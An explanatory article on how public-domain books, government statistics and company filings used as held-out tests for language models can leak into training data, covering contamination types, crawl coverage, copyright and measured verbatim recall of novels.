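# Public-Domain Books, Official Statistics and Company Filings as Held-Out Tests for Language Models

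## What a held-out source is and what can leak from it

A held-out source is a document that researchers use to test a language model because they assume the model was not trained on it. Public-domain novels, government statistical releases and the annual reports of listed companies are often used this way. They are also on the open web, where AI developers gather training text, so the assumption can be wrong. If it is, a good score may reflect the model's memory of the document rather than its ability.

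### Pre-training and the knowledge cutoff

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It learns to do this in pre-training, when the developer feeds it a very large body of text, the pre-training corpus. After each batch, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make that text a little more probable. Further training, called post-training, then turns the model into a usable assistant. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources it lists include Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and government and legal sites that the company's own crawler visited.

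Training makes the text in the corpus more probable under the model. A passage or figure that recurs in the corpus can become so probable that the model reproduces it exactly, even though training doesn't store documents as files.

The knowledge cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training text, but developers define it differently. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists the training data cutoff separately. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, although the company's crawler ran until about May and its latest data collection dates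 from 6 August. A document published in May 2026 may therefore be in the training data even though it came out after the stated cutoff.

Evaluators test a model on held-out text to estimate how well it will handle new documents, such as next quarter's filing. If the text was in the training corpus, the model may answer correctly by recalling it, which it can't do with a new document.

### Three kinds of source

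Books enter the public domain when their copyright expires. Hill and colleagues used such books to build the Children's Book Test in 2015. In this test, a model reads twenty consecutive sentences of a story and must supply the word missing from the next one. A test is contaminated when training data contains material from it or text that gives away its answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search of GPT-3's training data for runs of thirteen words shared with the Children's Book Test found the test nearly entirely contaminated.

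Government agencies release official statistics, such as figures for unemployment, inflation and output, on a fixed calendar. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) presents LiveMacroEval, a test in which models estimate headline US indicators before the agencies publish them. The test runs before publication because a model may have memorised any past release.

Company filings are the reports that listed companies must submit to a regulator. In the United States, the main one is the annual report on Form 10-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission publishes in its free database, EDGAR. *Fin-RATE* (2026) is a set of questions about such filings, including some that require exact extraction from a single segment of one document.

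Test builders like these sources for practical reasons. A novel or a 10-K is long enough to test whether a model can find one detail among tens of thousands of words. An agency or a company has already vouched for its figures, so they can serve as the answer key. Researchers can usually publish the documents with the test, so others can repeat it. These qualities also appeal to people who assemble training corpora.

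### Four things a model may have met

Asking whether a model has "seen" a source combines several questions. One example of a source is NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* for the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025, which lists the chipmaker's revenue as $130,497 million.

The model may have met the document itself, on EDGAR or on one of the sites that copy filings.

A model may have learned the facts in a held-out document from other sources. NVIDIA (2025) reported its annual revenue, rounded to $130.5 billion, in a press release on 26 February 2025, and news stories and later filings repeat such figures. A developer who deleted the 10-K from the corpus would leave these other sources in place.

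A model may have been trained on a test question together with its answer. This can happen in pre-training if somebody has posted the finished test online. Sainz and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, point out that test material can also enter during fine-tuning and in updates after a model's release. OpenAI says it may train on interactions with ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, so a tester who types questions into a chat window may be adding them to the training data.

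Finally, the model may have learned about later outcomes, such as the next year's revenue or a crash in the share price. It can learn these from other texts, even if the document itself is not in the corpus. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) contrasts this with the "training leakage" described in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (Ludwig and colleagues, 2024). Training leakage concerns whether the particular texts in a researcher's sample were in the training data.

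*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related scheme with four levels of contamination. The first level is material on the same topic or from the same origin as the test. The second is information about the test, such as its metadata or how its answers are distributed. The third is the test data without answers, and the fourth is the test data with answers. Higher levels are more severe but easier to detect. Leaks can be hard to detect in tests built on public documents, because restated facts and later outcomes may share hardly any wording with the test.

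### Leaked inputs and leaked answers

The technical literature often makes a simpler distinction. Ravaut and colleagues write a test item as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct answer, or label. Input contamination means the training data contained only x, while input-plus-label contamination means it contained both x and y.

Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured both kinds of leak by searching C4, a cleaned web crawl, for exact copies of test items. One test, QNLI, asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. Tests built on public documents will probably show the same pattern, because the source text was online long before anybody wrote questions about it.

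In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on clean and deliberately contaminated corpora to measure how much each kind of leak raises a score. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the clean model scored 9.07 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer. Adding the test's input texts to the corpus raised this to 9.78, and adding prompts and answers as well raised it to 11.45. On a sentiment test, however, adding texts alone raised accuracy more, from 48.3% to 54.9%, while adding texts with labels raised it only to 51.0%.

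Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a similar experiment on translation with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They dropped the roughly 10% of test items that their corpus already contained, trained a clean baseline, and then added the remaining items to the training data in controlled amounts. Adding sentences paired with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, and the smaller model's by about 9. Adding only the originals or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. To check whether the models had really improved at translation, they also tested them on a newer test set that had not leaked, where the gains were up to 26 points smaller.

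Despite these results, input contamination can still do harm in tests built on books, statistics or filings, because the input often contains the answer. A 10-K states the company's revenue and a statistical release is mostly a list of answers, whereas a German sentence does not contain its English translation. When a question asks for a fact stated in the text, leaking the input also leaks the label, though not the wording of the question. The distinction between leaked inputs and leaked labels still matters when somebody had to compose the answer, as with a summary of a novel. Model size also matters, since the larger of the two translation models was more sensitive to contamination and the leading commercial models are larger still.

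Some researchers do not count leaked inputs as contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) use the word only for leaks that give a signal of the correct label. They class training on inputs alone as transductive learning, a recognised technique. But they also count a book-summary test as contaminated if the corpus holds a different summary of the same book. By that standard, a 10-K in the corpus also contaminates a question about the revenue it reports, so the disagreement over leaked inputs is smaller for these sources than it first appears.

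### Future-invariant and future-variant tasks

Whether later outcomes matter depends on what the test asks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues state the condition formally. Let Qₜ be a task posed as of date t, with only the material available by then. Let θ stand for the parameters of the fully trained model, and θₜ for the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from text up to t alone. Write δ(θ, Qₜ) for the answer that a model with parameters θ scores highest. The task is future-invariant if

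δ(θₜ, Qₜ) = δ(θ, Qₜ)

and future-variant if the two answers differ. In words, a task is future-invariant when a model whose training text stopped at t would give the same answer as the model that exists.

Their illustration is a 2007 article about housing. When asked for the article's tone, a model trained only on text up to 2007 might answer "optimistic", while one whose training data covers the 2008 financial crisis might answer "negative". Both models receive the same article, which contains nothing from after 2007. The later information is in the second model's parameters, so checking the dates of the supplied documents does not catch it.

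A researcher can rarely run this comparison, because for most commercial models no version with parameters θₜ exists. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore suggest asking instead whether an analyst's answer would differ if the analyst knew what happened after t. By that test, it is probably safe to have a model extract names, dates and reported numbers, count words or identify a language. Forecasting is unsafe, as are rating sentiment, picking out "important" passages and judging whether two documents are similar in an economically meaningful way. A task worded as extraction can also be unsafe. If a model is asked to extract all the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call, which risks stand out depends on which of them came true.

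The rule differs slightly from the formula because it concerns the right answer, while the formula compares the answers two models would give. A model trained on data up to t might be unable to give a company's revenue, while the full model might give it correctly because its training data included later articles. Their answers then differ even though the right answer never changed. The simplest approach is to follow the rule, treating future-invariance as a property of the question, and to consider separately what a given model has memorised.

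### One annual report, three tasks

A tester can use NVIDIA's 10-K for fiscal 2025 in three different tests. The tester can give a model the report and ask it for that year's revenue, ask for the revenue without giving it the report, or give it the report and ask for a forecast of the next year's revenue.

Asking a model for a figure without giving it the report is a closed-book test. Apart from a lucky guess, the answer "$130,497 million" can only come from memory. The model could have learned it from the filing, a later filing that repeats the figure, or a leaked answer key. The test therefore measures exposure to the figure, not the ability to read a report. Such exposure is common. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, asked two current models for 126 annual revenue figures of US companies from fiscal 2018 to 2024. A Qwen model came within 5% of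 the true figure in 49.2% of attempts, and a DeepSeek model did so in about 84%.

The forecast is future-variant, and knowledge of later outcomes spoils it as a test. NVIDIA's revenue grew by 114% in fiscal 2025, and the same growth in fiscal 2026 would have brought it to about $279 billion. NVIDIA reported growth of 65%, to $215.938 billion. It filed the 10-K for fiscal 2026 on 25 February 2026, according to the filing data in its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). That date is before the stated cutoff of GPT-6 Astra and the June 2026 date that Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5.2. If either model is given the fiscal 2025 report and forecasts $216 billion, we can't tell from the answer whether it reasoned well or remembered the result. Economists use the term "lookahead bias" for apparent forecasting skill that comes from remembering the outcome.

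Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a poor forecast doesn't rule out leakage either, because a model can hold the outcome in its parameters without using it. Ye's results fit this argument. The DeepSeek model recalled most revenue figures when asked directly, but it was right in only 29 of 48 cases when it had to predict from older filings which of two companies would grow faster. Hiding the companies' names did not change that number.

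Extraction from the supplied report is the least exposed to leakage of the three tasks, because the report states the right answer, later events do not change it, and a model that reads carefully needs no memory. But a model that memorized the answer during training, such as $130,497 million, can give it without using the report, and its output will be identical to that of a model that read the report. The test then overstates reading ability, and the error shows up only when the model is tested on a new filing.

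Researchers can tell whether a model is using its memory or the text it was given when the two disagree. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave nine models short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects to write out as sentences. The researchers left some of the facts true and put wrong names or dates in others. The models mostly followed the input. On a scale from 1 to 5, their faithfulness to it was only 0.05 points lower for the altered facts. In one exception, Meta's Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the historical date, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly.

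That average may overstate how well the models would do on famous companies. The facts were chosen to be obscure, and even the best of the nine models correctly sorted them as true, altered or invented only 54% of the time, so the models often had little memory for the text to contradict. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often fell back on what they remembered in a harder setting, where they had to combine a false premise with other things they knew. Official statistics can produce conflicts between text and memory without any tampering, because agencies revise their figures. A first release may give one growth rate while most later texts give another, and a model asked to extract the number from the release could return the revised one.

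## How books, statistics and filings enter training data

Developers can collect a novel, a statistical release or a 10-K by crawling the website that hosts it or by downloading a collection that includes it. Even if they never collect the document itself, they may collect other texts that repeat its contents, such as a study guide to the novel or a news story about the unemployment rate.

### Web crawls

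Most pre-training text comes from the web. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach used by nearly all developers back to GPT-3, which combined large-scale processing of Common Crawl with digitised sources such as books. Leading developers rarely publish their training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues) notes that this is true even of Llama 3 and Mixtral, models that anyone can download. Open corpora are therefore the best guide to what the private datasets contain. One of these, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl.

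FineWeb comes from ordinary web pages, but many government reports and corporate annual reports are PDF files, which builders of open corpora used less until recently. Hugging Face, the AI company that made FineWeb, reports in *FinePDFs* (2025) that it had "effectively exhausted" the web pages in Common Crawl by the beginning of 2025 and so turned to the PDFs in the same archive. The resulting corpus has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists the Italian part of this corpus among the EngGPT2 model's training data.

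Some developers, including OpenAI, also run their own crawlers, so a document's absence from Common Crawl doesn't show that a commercial model wasn't trained on it.

### Collections built for training

Lawsuits over copyrighted training text have led several groups to assemble large collections that developers can use with less legal risk. Old books and government documents are obvious sources for these collections.

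*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathers 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. One source is the US Government Publishing Office, whose documents include budget reports and economic indicators. Langlais and colleagues built Common Corpus, a multilingual dataset with separate parts for culture, government, science and code. Its finance section contains 10-K filings for 1993 to 2024, along with documents from the French financial regulator and the World Trade Organization.

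*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) concentrates on legal and administrative documents, and EDGAR supplies nearly three quarters of its estimated tokens. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) releases the public-domain books among those Google scanned at Harvard Library. At least 60% of the scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920.

| Collection | Total size | Books | Government documents | Company filings | Described by |
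|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Over 130,000 US books from before 1929, over 130,000 from the Library of Congress, and Project Gutenberg | Over 2.7 million from the Government Publishing Office, plus other sources | None listed | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens | 886 billion tokens, including newspapers | 407 billion tokens, including financial documents | 9.7 billion tokens of 10-Ks | Langlais and colleagues |
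| KL3M | 132 million documents, an estimated 1.35 trillion tokens | No separate source | About 373 billion tokens, including court records and patents | 74 million EDGAR documents, an estimated 975 billion tokens | Bommarito and colleagues |
| Institutional Books | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | The whole collection | No separate source | None | Cargnelutti and colleagues |

These totals overlap. Both the Common Pile and Common Corpus contain the Library of Congress's "Selected Digitized Books", so a model trained on both would be trained on many of the same volumes twice unless the developer removed the duplicates. Developers also repeat text on purpose. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on 1 trillion tokens, they used their smaller sources six times each because they assumed these were high quality. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, some sources appeared as many as 16 times.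 A small collection can therefore influence a model more than its size suggests.

KL3M also includes exercises made from its documents. The first release has question-answer pairs from government FAQs and federal regulations, and summarization tasks that use a document's own abstract or summary as the answer. The project's overview also lists prediction tasks based on economic reports, but these are not among the five types of resource in the first release. Such exercises put both the question and the answer in the training data. A tester who independently writes questions about the same regulation may produce items very similar to ones a model was trained on.

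Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have used public documents from collections like these as training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 97.7% of its training corpus, or 52.7 billion tokens, drawn from Institutional Books. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch-first training set, reuses English and German public-domain collections from Common Corpus and adds Dutch and Belgian government documents. *OctoLong* (2026) presents a coding model, but its training mix includes 25,669 samples of 10-K filings from a dataset published by PleIAs, the company behind Common Corpus.

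*The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) built a 400-million-token corpus from ten years of annual, quarterly and proxy filings for 1,000 companies, downloaded directly from EDGAR. Earlier, company filings supplied about 2% of the training tokens for BloombergGPT, a 2023 finance model.

Choosing old books in a less common language offers limited protection against a model having trained on them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish published before 1918. Anyone can download the full text of 294,369 documents in the corpus from Hugging Face.

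This demand comes partly from developers' need for long documents, which they use to teach models to use distant parts of a text. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted more than 629,000 volumes with over 100,000 tokens each and recommend the collection for both training and evaluation on long texts. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports training on Project Gutenberg and on Pile of Law, a collection of court opinions, contracts, statutes and regulatory filings. Pile of Law was its most concentrated source of naturally long documents, mainly because of the contracts.

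None of these disclosures shows which collections the leading commercial models were trained on. But the files are public and mostly free to use, so a tester has no good reason to assume a large developer left them out.

### Copyright and permission to train

Books, statistics and filings are all easy to obtain, but their legal status differs.

US official statistics have no copyright because Section 105 of the US copyright statute excludes works of the federal government, which covers what federal employees write as part of their jobs. Kandpal and colleagues warn that a government report can still quote copyrighted material. Rules differ outside the US. Bommarito and colleagues point out that the United Kingdom keeps many government works under Crown Copyright or releases them only under licence. The European Commission lets people reuse its documents if they acknowledge the source.

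Books enter the public domain when their copyright expires. For older books published in the United States, US copyright lasts 95 years from publication, so those published before 1929 were in the public domain by 1 January 2024, and those published before 1931 by January 2026. Many other countries count 70 years from the author's death instead, and Langlais and colleagues applied that rule to authors from outside the United States. A book can therefore be in the public domain in one country and protected in another, and a modern translation of an old book has its own copyright.

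Company filings are public but not in the public domain. A company writes its own 10-K, so section 105 doesn't apply, and most filings on EDGAR are too recent for their copyright to have expired. Bommarito and colleagues check whether a text was free of copyright when created, then whether it has since entered the public domain, and, if neither is true, whether its licence or terms of use grant enough rights to train a model. Federal websites pass the first test and patents pass the second. They accept EDGAR filings only on the third, reasoning that securities law requires companies to disclose them and that EDGAR's terms give the public sufficient rights.

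Langlais and colleagues describe the whole finance section of their collection, 10-Ks included, as public domain, while Kandpal and colleagues list no company filings among their government sources. KL3M's account is the most careful of the three because it distinguishes public access to a filing from ownership of its text. A tester who republishes extracts from 10-Ks would do better to cite securities law and EDGAR's terms than to label the extracts "public domain".

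The documents that are easiest to publish in a test are also easy to train on, because the same permissions usually cover both uses. Kandpal and colleagues use a standard definition of "open", under which anyone may use, modify and share a text for any purpose, including training. If a tester may post a statistical release online with a set of questions, a developer may usually add the same release to a training corpus.

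A licence can partly separate the two permissions. Harvard's team first released the text of Institutional Books for noncommercial use only, and asked users to accept terms and give contact details before downloading it. But the books are in the public domain, and developers can get other copies of many of them from the Internet Archive or Project Gutenberg.

Copyright does not reliably keep a text out of training data. Bommarito and colleagues say that practically all language models use copyrighted material without consent, and developers have defended this in court as fair use. A restrictive licence on a test document is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on it. An open licence removes one obstacle to training, but the developer still has to find the document and extract its text.

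### What crawls miss

Langlais and colleagues found that web crawls miss much of this open material. When they compared Common Corpus with the top 1,000 web domains in FineWeb, less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. They describe an "open data paradox" in which major sources of open content are hard to find online and even scarcer in the leading training corpora. File format partly explains this, because a crawler tends to collect the web page with a paper's abstract, while Common Corpus has the full paper from the PDF.

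Common Crawl also stores only the beginning of a large file. Until March 2025, it cut files off at 1 MiB (about a million bytes). In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which researchers had later downloaded complete copies. The limit had truncated 23% of the PDFs. These were mostly long documents, and they held 63% of the text.

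A truncated PDF is often useless, because software needs information from the missing part to find and read the pages. Foppiano recreated the fragments and ran two common text extractors on them. If E is the share of all text that sits in truncated documents and r is the share of that text an extractor recovers, then the share lost is

E(1 − r).

The better extractor recovered 11.4% of the text, for a loss of about 56% (0.631 × (1 − 0.114)). The other recovered 1.4%, for a loss of about 62%. So a pipeline that relied on the stored files would have missed more than half of the text in these PDFs.

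The limit is now 5 MiB. Applied to the same files, it would still cut off 6% of the documents and 30% of the text. Even with the better extractor, nearly 78% of the PDFs over the new limit yielded no text.

This evidence suggests that a long, obscure PDF is less likely to be in a model's training data than a famous novel or a large company's 10-K. A 300-page report from a regional statistics office could easily be on the open web for ten years without its text reaching a corpus made from Common Crawl. But for several reasons, it isn't safe to assume that a model hasn't seen such a report.

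The overlap figure covers only FineWeb's top domains. It does not measure how much of Common Corpus appears on the many smaller sites in FineWeb, or under a different address on the large ones. The comparison also matched pages, so it would miss a web page that repeats the contents of a PDF.

Newer corpora include some of the text that earlier ones missed. Hugging Face went back to the original websites for the PDFs that Common Crawl had truncated and recovered 53.5% of them, according to Foppiano. Common Corpus, which is published for others to train on, includes text from PDFs that crawls often miss. A report that was absent from the corpora of 2023 may therefore be in those of 2026, so testers can't assume that a newer model lacks knowledge of a document just because its predecessor did.

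Truncation also depends more on a file's size than on its obscurity. The median truncated PDF in Foppiano's study was 2.62 megabytes, while the median for the rest was 190 kilobytes. A four-page statistical release will usually fit under the limit, however few people read it. Common Crawl truncated only 2.2% of ordinary web pages under the old limit and 0.04% under the new one. Most of the recent 10-Ks on EDGAR are in this format.

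Crawl records can also overstate exposure. The better extractor opened 98.9% of the truncated PDFs without an error, but 72.4% of them yielded no text. A developer's log could list such a file as processed even though none of its text reached the model. To establish exposure, a tester therefore has to search the text of a corpus, not just its list of addresses.

### Restatement by others

The main facts in a PDF may reach a corpus even if the PDF does not. Students and teachers summarize novels, journalists report the unemployment rate within minutes of its release, and analysts write about a company's earnings before the company files its 10-K. Developers also collect some secondhand material deliberately. *OctoLong*'s training mix includes 2,011 samples from BookSum, which pairs books and chapters with summaries. Common Corpus includes the facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to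 Wikipedia, written out as short phrases such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". A model could use such material to answer questions about a book or a country without having been trained on the original source.

The best measurement of restatement in a real corpus comes from coding tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates" of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. A training text is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even when their wording differs.

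The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data. They converted every training text and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then took the closest matches for each test item and used a language model to identify the true duplicates. In a hand check of 190 pairs, the model had mislabeled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates, but it missed a larger share of the true duplicates, including 30.4% of one type.

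A search of pre-training data found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming competition site. These are probably underestimates, because the search missed some duplicates and covered only a small sample of the data.

Standard filters would have caught few of these duplicates. To remove test material, developers commonly search for runs of words or characters that a training text shares with a test item. GPT-3's rule, which looks for shared runs of thirteen words, removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. Applying all the filters tested removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

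To see whether such duplicates raise scores, the team trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They had found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data. When they included duplicates at roughly the rate they had estimated from the corpus, accuracy on the other half of the test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were only similar to MuSR items hardly changed the score. Gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, but the one for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it with or without the extra training.

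The figures for MBPP and CodeForces can't be applied directly to books, statistics or filings. Programmers often invent the same exercise independently because there are only so many simple tasks to set, whereas every copy of a company's revenue figure goes back to the company itself. The number of copies should therefore depend on how many people write about the company. NVIDIA's annual revenue appears in many places, while a small manufacturer's lease costs may appear only in its 10-K. Learning one company's revenue also doesn't reveal another's, so there is less reason to expect gains on questions whose answers weren't in the training data.

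The filters probably have the same weakness here. A news story that gives NVIDIA's annual revenue contains the answer to a test question about it, but the story and the question may not share thirteen consecutive words, so a standard filter could leave the story in the corpus.

Developers may also be adding reworded texts to training data themselves. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier version of the same study, Spiesberger and colleagues note that synthetic data pipelines now often reword texts on a large scale. Olmo 3's pre-training data has relatively little of this material, so the corpora behind some commercial models may contain more semantic duplicates than the study found. If a developer runs a public report through such a pipeline, the model may learn the report's figures from several differently worded versions.

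## How much of public-domain books models can recall

Some models can reproduce a few famous novels almost word for word, but hardly a sentence of most other books in their training data. A model may therefore be unable to recall a book it was trained on.

Language-modelling tests measure how well a model predicts each next word of a text, often taken from books or Wikipedia. OpenAI planned to run several of these tests on GPT-3 in 2020, but found that its training data contained almost all of four Wikipedia-based tests and the Children's Book Test. It omitted those results from its report, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and relied mainly on the Penn Treebank, which was too old to be affected.

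*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) tested which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 could recall by having them fill in a character's name that had been blanked out of a short passage. The passages contained no other names, so a reader who didn't know the passage could hardly guess the answer. The models did best on famous out-of-copyright books and on popular science fiction and fantasy. They did poorly on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. They tended to recall a book better if passages from it appeared more often on the web.

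### Measuring verbatim recall

A name test shows that a model can recall something about a passage, but not how much of the book it could write out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured this directly in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Their method needs the probability that a model gives to each token, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

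They take a passage of 100 tokens, usually 300 to 400 characters, and split it in half. The first 50 tokens are the prompt, and the last 50 are the continuation that the model has to reproduce exactly. If the tokens are t₁ to t₁₀₀, the probability p of the exact continuation is

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁…t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁…t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁…t₉₉).

Each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given all the correct tokens before it. For example, if a continuation had three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, p would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, so the model would reproduce the continuation about two times in three.

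Over 50 tokens, p becomes tiny unless the model gives each token a very high probability. If every token has a probability of 99%, p is about 60%. At 90% per token it falls to about 0.5%, and at 80% to about 0.001%. The researchers count a continuation as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, meaning the model would produce it at least once in every 1,000 attempts on average. Running the real passage through the model once gives all the probabilities, so they don't have to make those attempts.

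To cover a whole book, they move the 100-token window forward by ten characters and repeat the calculation until they reach the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it yields about 27,000 overlapping windows. The result for the book is its coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted continuation ÷ all characters in the book.

Every window supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so a model with high coverage can't necessarily recite a book from beginning to end. In one case, though, the team got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words.

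A model might also produce the right words by chance or by writing plausible English. To check for this, Cooper and colleagues tested four books published in 2025, after all the models had been trained. They extracted copyright notices and quotations from older sources, but no text unique to these books. *Careless People*, for example, begins with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, and Llama 3.1 70B gave the rest of that quotation a probability of 2.8%. A new book can therefore contain passages that a model has memorized from elsewhere.

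The threshold is deliberately strict, so the figures probably understate what the models have memorized. The method also requires an exact match, so a single changed comma counts as a failure. The 2026 paper *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* covers near copies like this.

### Results by book and model

The team tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They picked 100 at random and the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, academic books and works by authors who were suing Meta. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, so their training data included all 200 books.

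Coverage varied enormously, as these percentages show:

| Book | Copyright status | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Liberty* | Public domain | 73.1 | 90.8 | 80.5 | 7.9 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | Public domain | 73.6 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 8.7 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | Public domain | 72.6 | 84.2 | 27.3 | 5.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | Public domain | 65.2 | 83.5 | 35.3 | 21.9 |
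| *Winnie the Pooh* | Public domain | 26.1 | 79.9 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| *Ulysses* | Public domain | 1.6 | 76.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with its sequel | Public domain | 42.9 | 48.8 | 38.0 | 8.3 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | In copyright | 34.8 | 96.3 | 58.2 | 1.7 |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | In copyright | 67.3 | 81.2 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| *The Alchemist* | In copyright | 11.9 | 49.1 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
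| *Beloved* | In copyright | 1.9 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* | Free licence | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| *Sandman Slim* | In copyright | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| *Toscanini* | In copyright | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about half or more of each of the seven public-domain books in the sample. Copyright status probably isn't the reason, since the model had memorized *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* just as thoroughly. Fame is a better explanation, because people copy and quote famous books all over the web. Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* has a licence that lets anyone share it, yet the model had memorized almost none of it. This is only one book, but it suggests that how often people copy a text matters more than whether they are allowed to.

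Some of the high figures understate how much of the book itself a model can recall. The *Nineteen Eighty-Four* file includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B had not memorized, so 81% coverage of the file is effectively the whole novel. Other modern editions of classics may contain similar material.

How much of a book one model can recall is a poor guide to how much another can. Coverage of *Ulysses* was 1.6% in the largest Llama 1 model, 10.1% in Llama 2 70B and 76.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, so the first result would not have justified using the book as a held-out test for the third model. Newer models don't always recall more, though. Coverage of *On Liberty* fell from 73% to 50% between Llama 1 and Llama 2 before rising to 91%.

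Larger models usually memorize more, but there are exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 57% of *Pride and Prejudice*, twice as much as Qwen 2.5 72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, though it did use some public-domain material. Phi 4 reproduced 22% of *Frankenstein* but less than 2% of *Harry Potter*, and the researchers also found all of the reproduced *Harry Potter* text on websites.

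A model's average recall across many books doesn't show how much it recalls of any one book. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but a developer could truthfully report that figure for a model that had memorized nearly all of *The Great Gatsby*.

Longer prompts can also draw out more memorized text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts don't bring out text that the model never memorized. Coverage of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, which was also in the training data, stayed close to zero at every prompt length.

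### Commercial models

Outsiders can't usually see the token probabilities of commercial models, so researchers have to judge what the models recall from the text they produce. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models and obtained almost the entire text of two public-domain and two in-copyright books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts on eleven in-copyright books yielded 10% or less of the text.

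The four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, came out in the first half of 2025. They are several generations behind current models, so their results can't be applied directly to a model such as Claude Fable 5.2. However, the open-weight models show the same pattern, and neither study suggests that newer models recall famous books less well.

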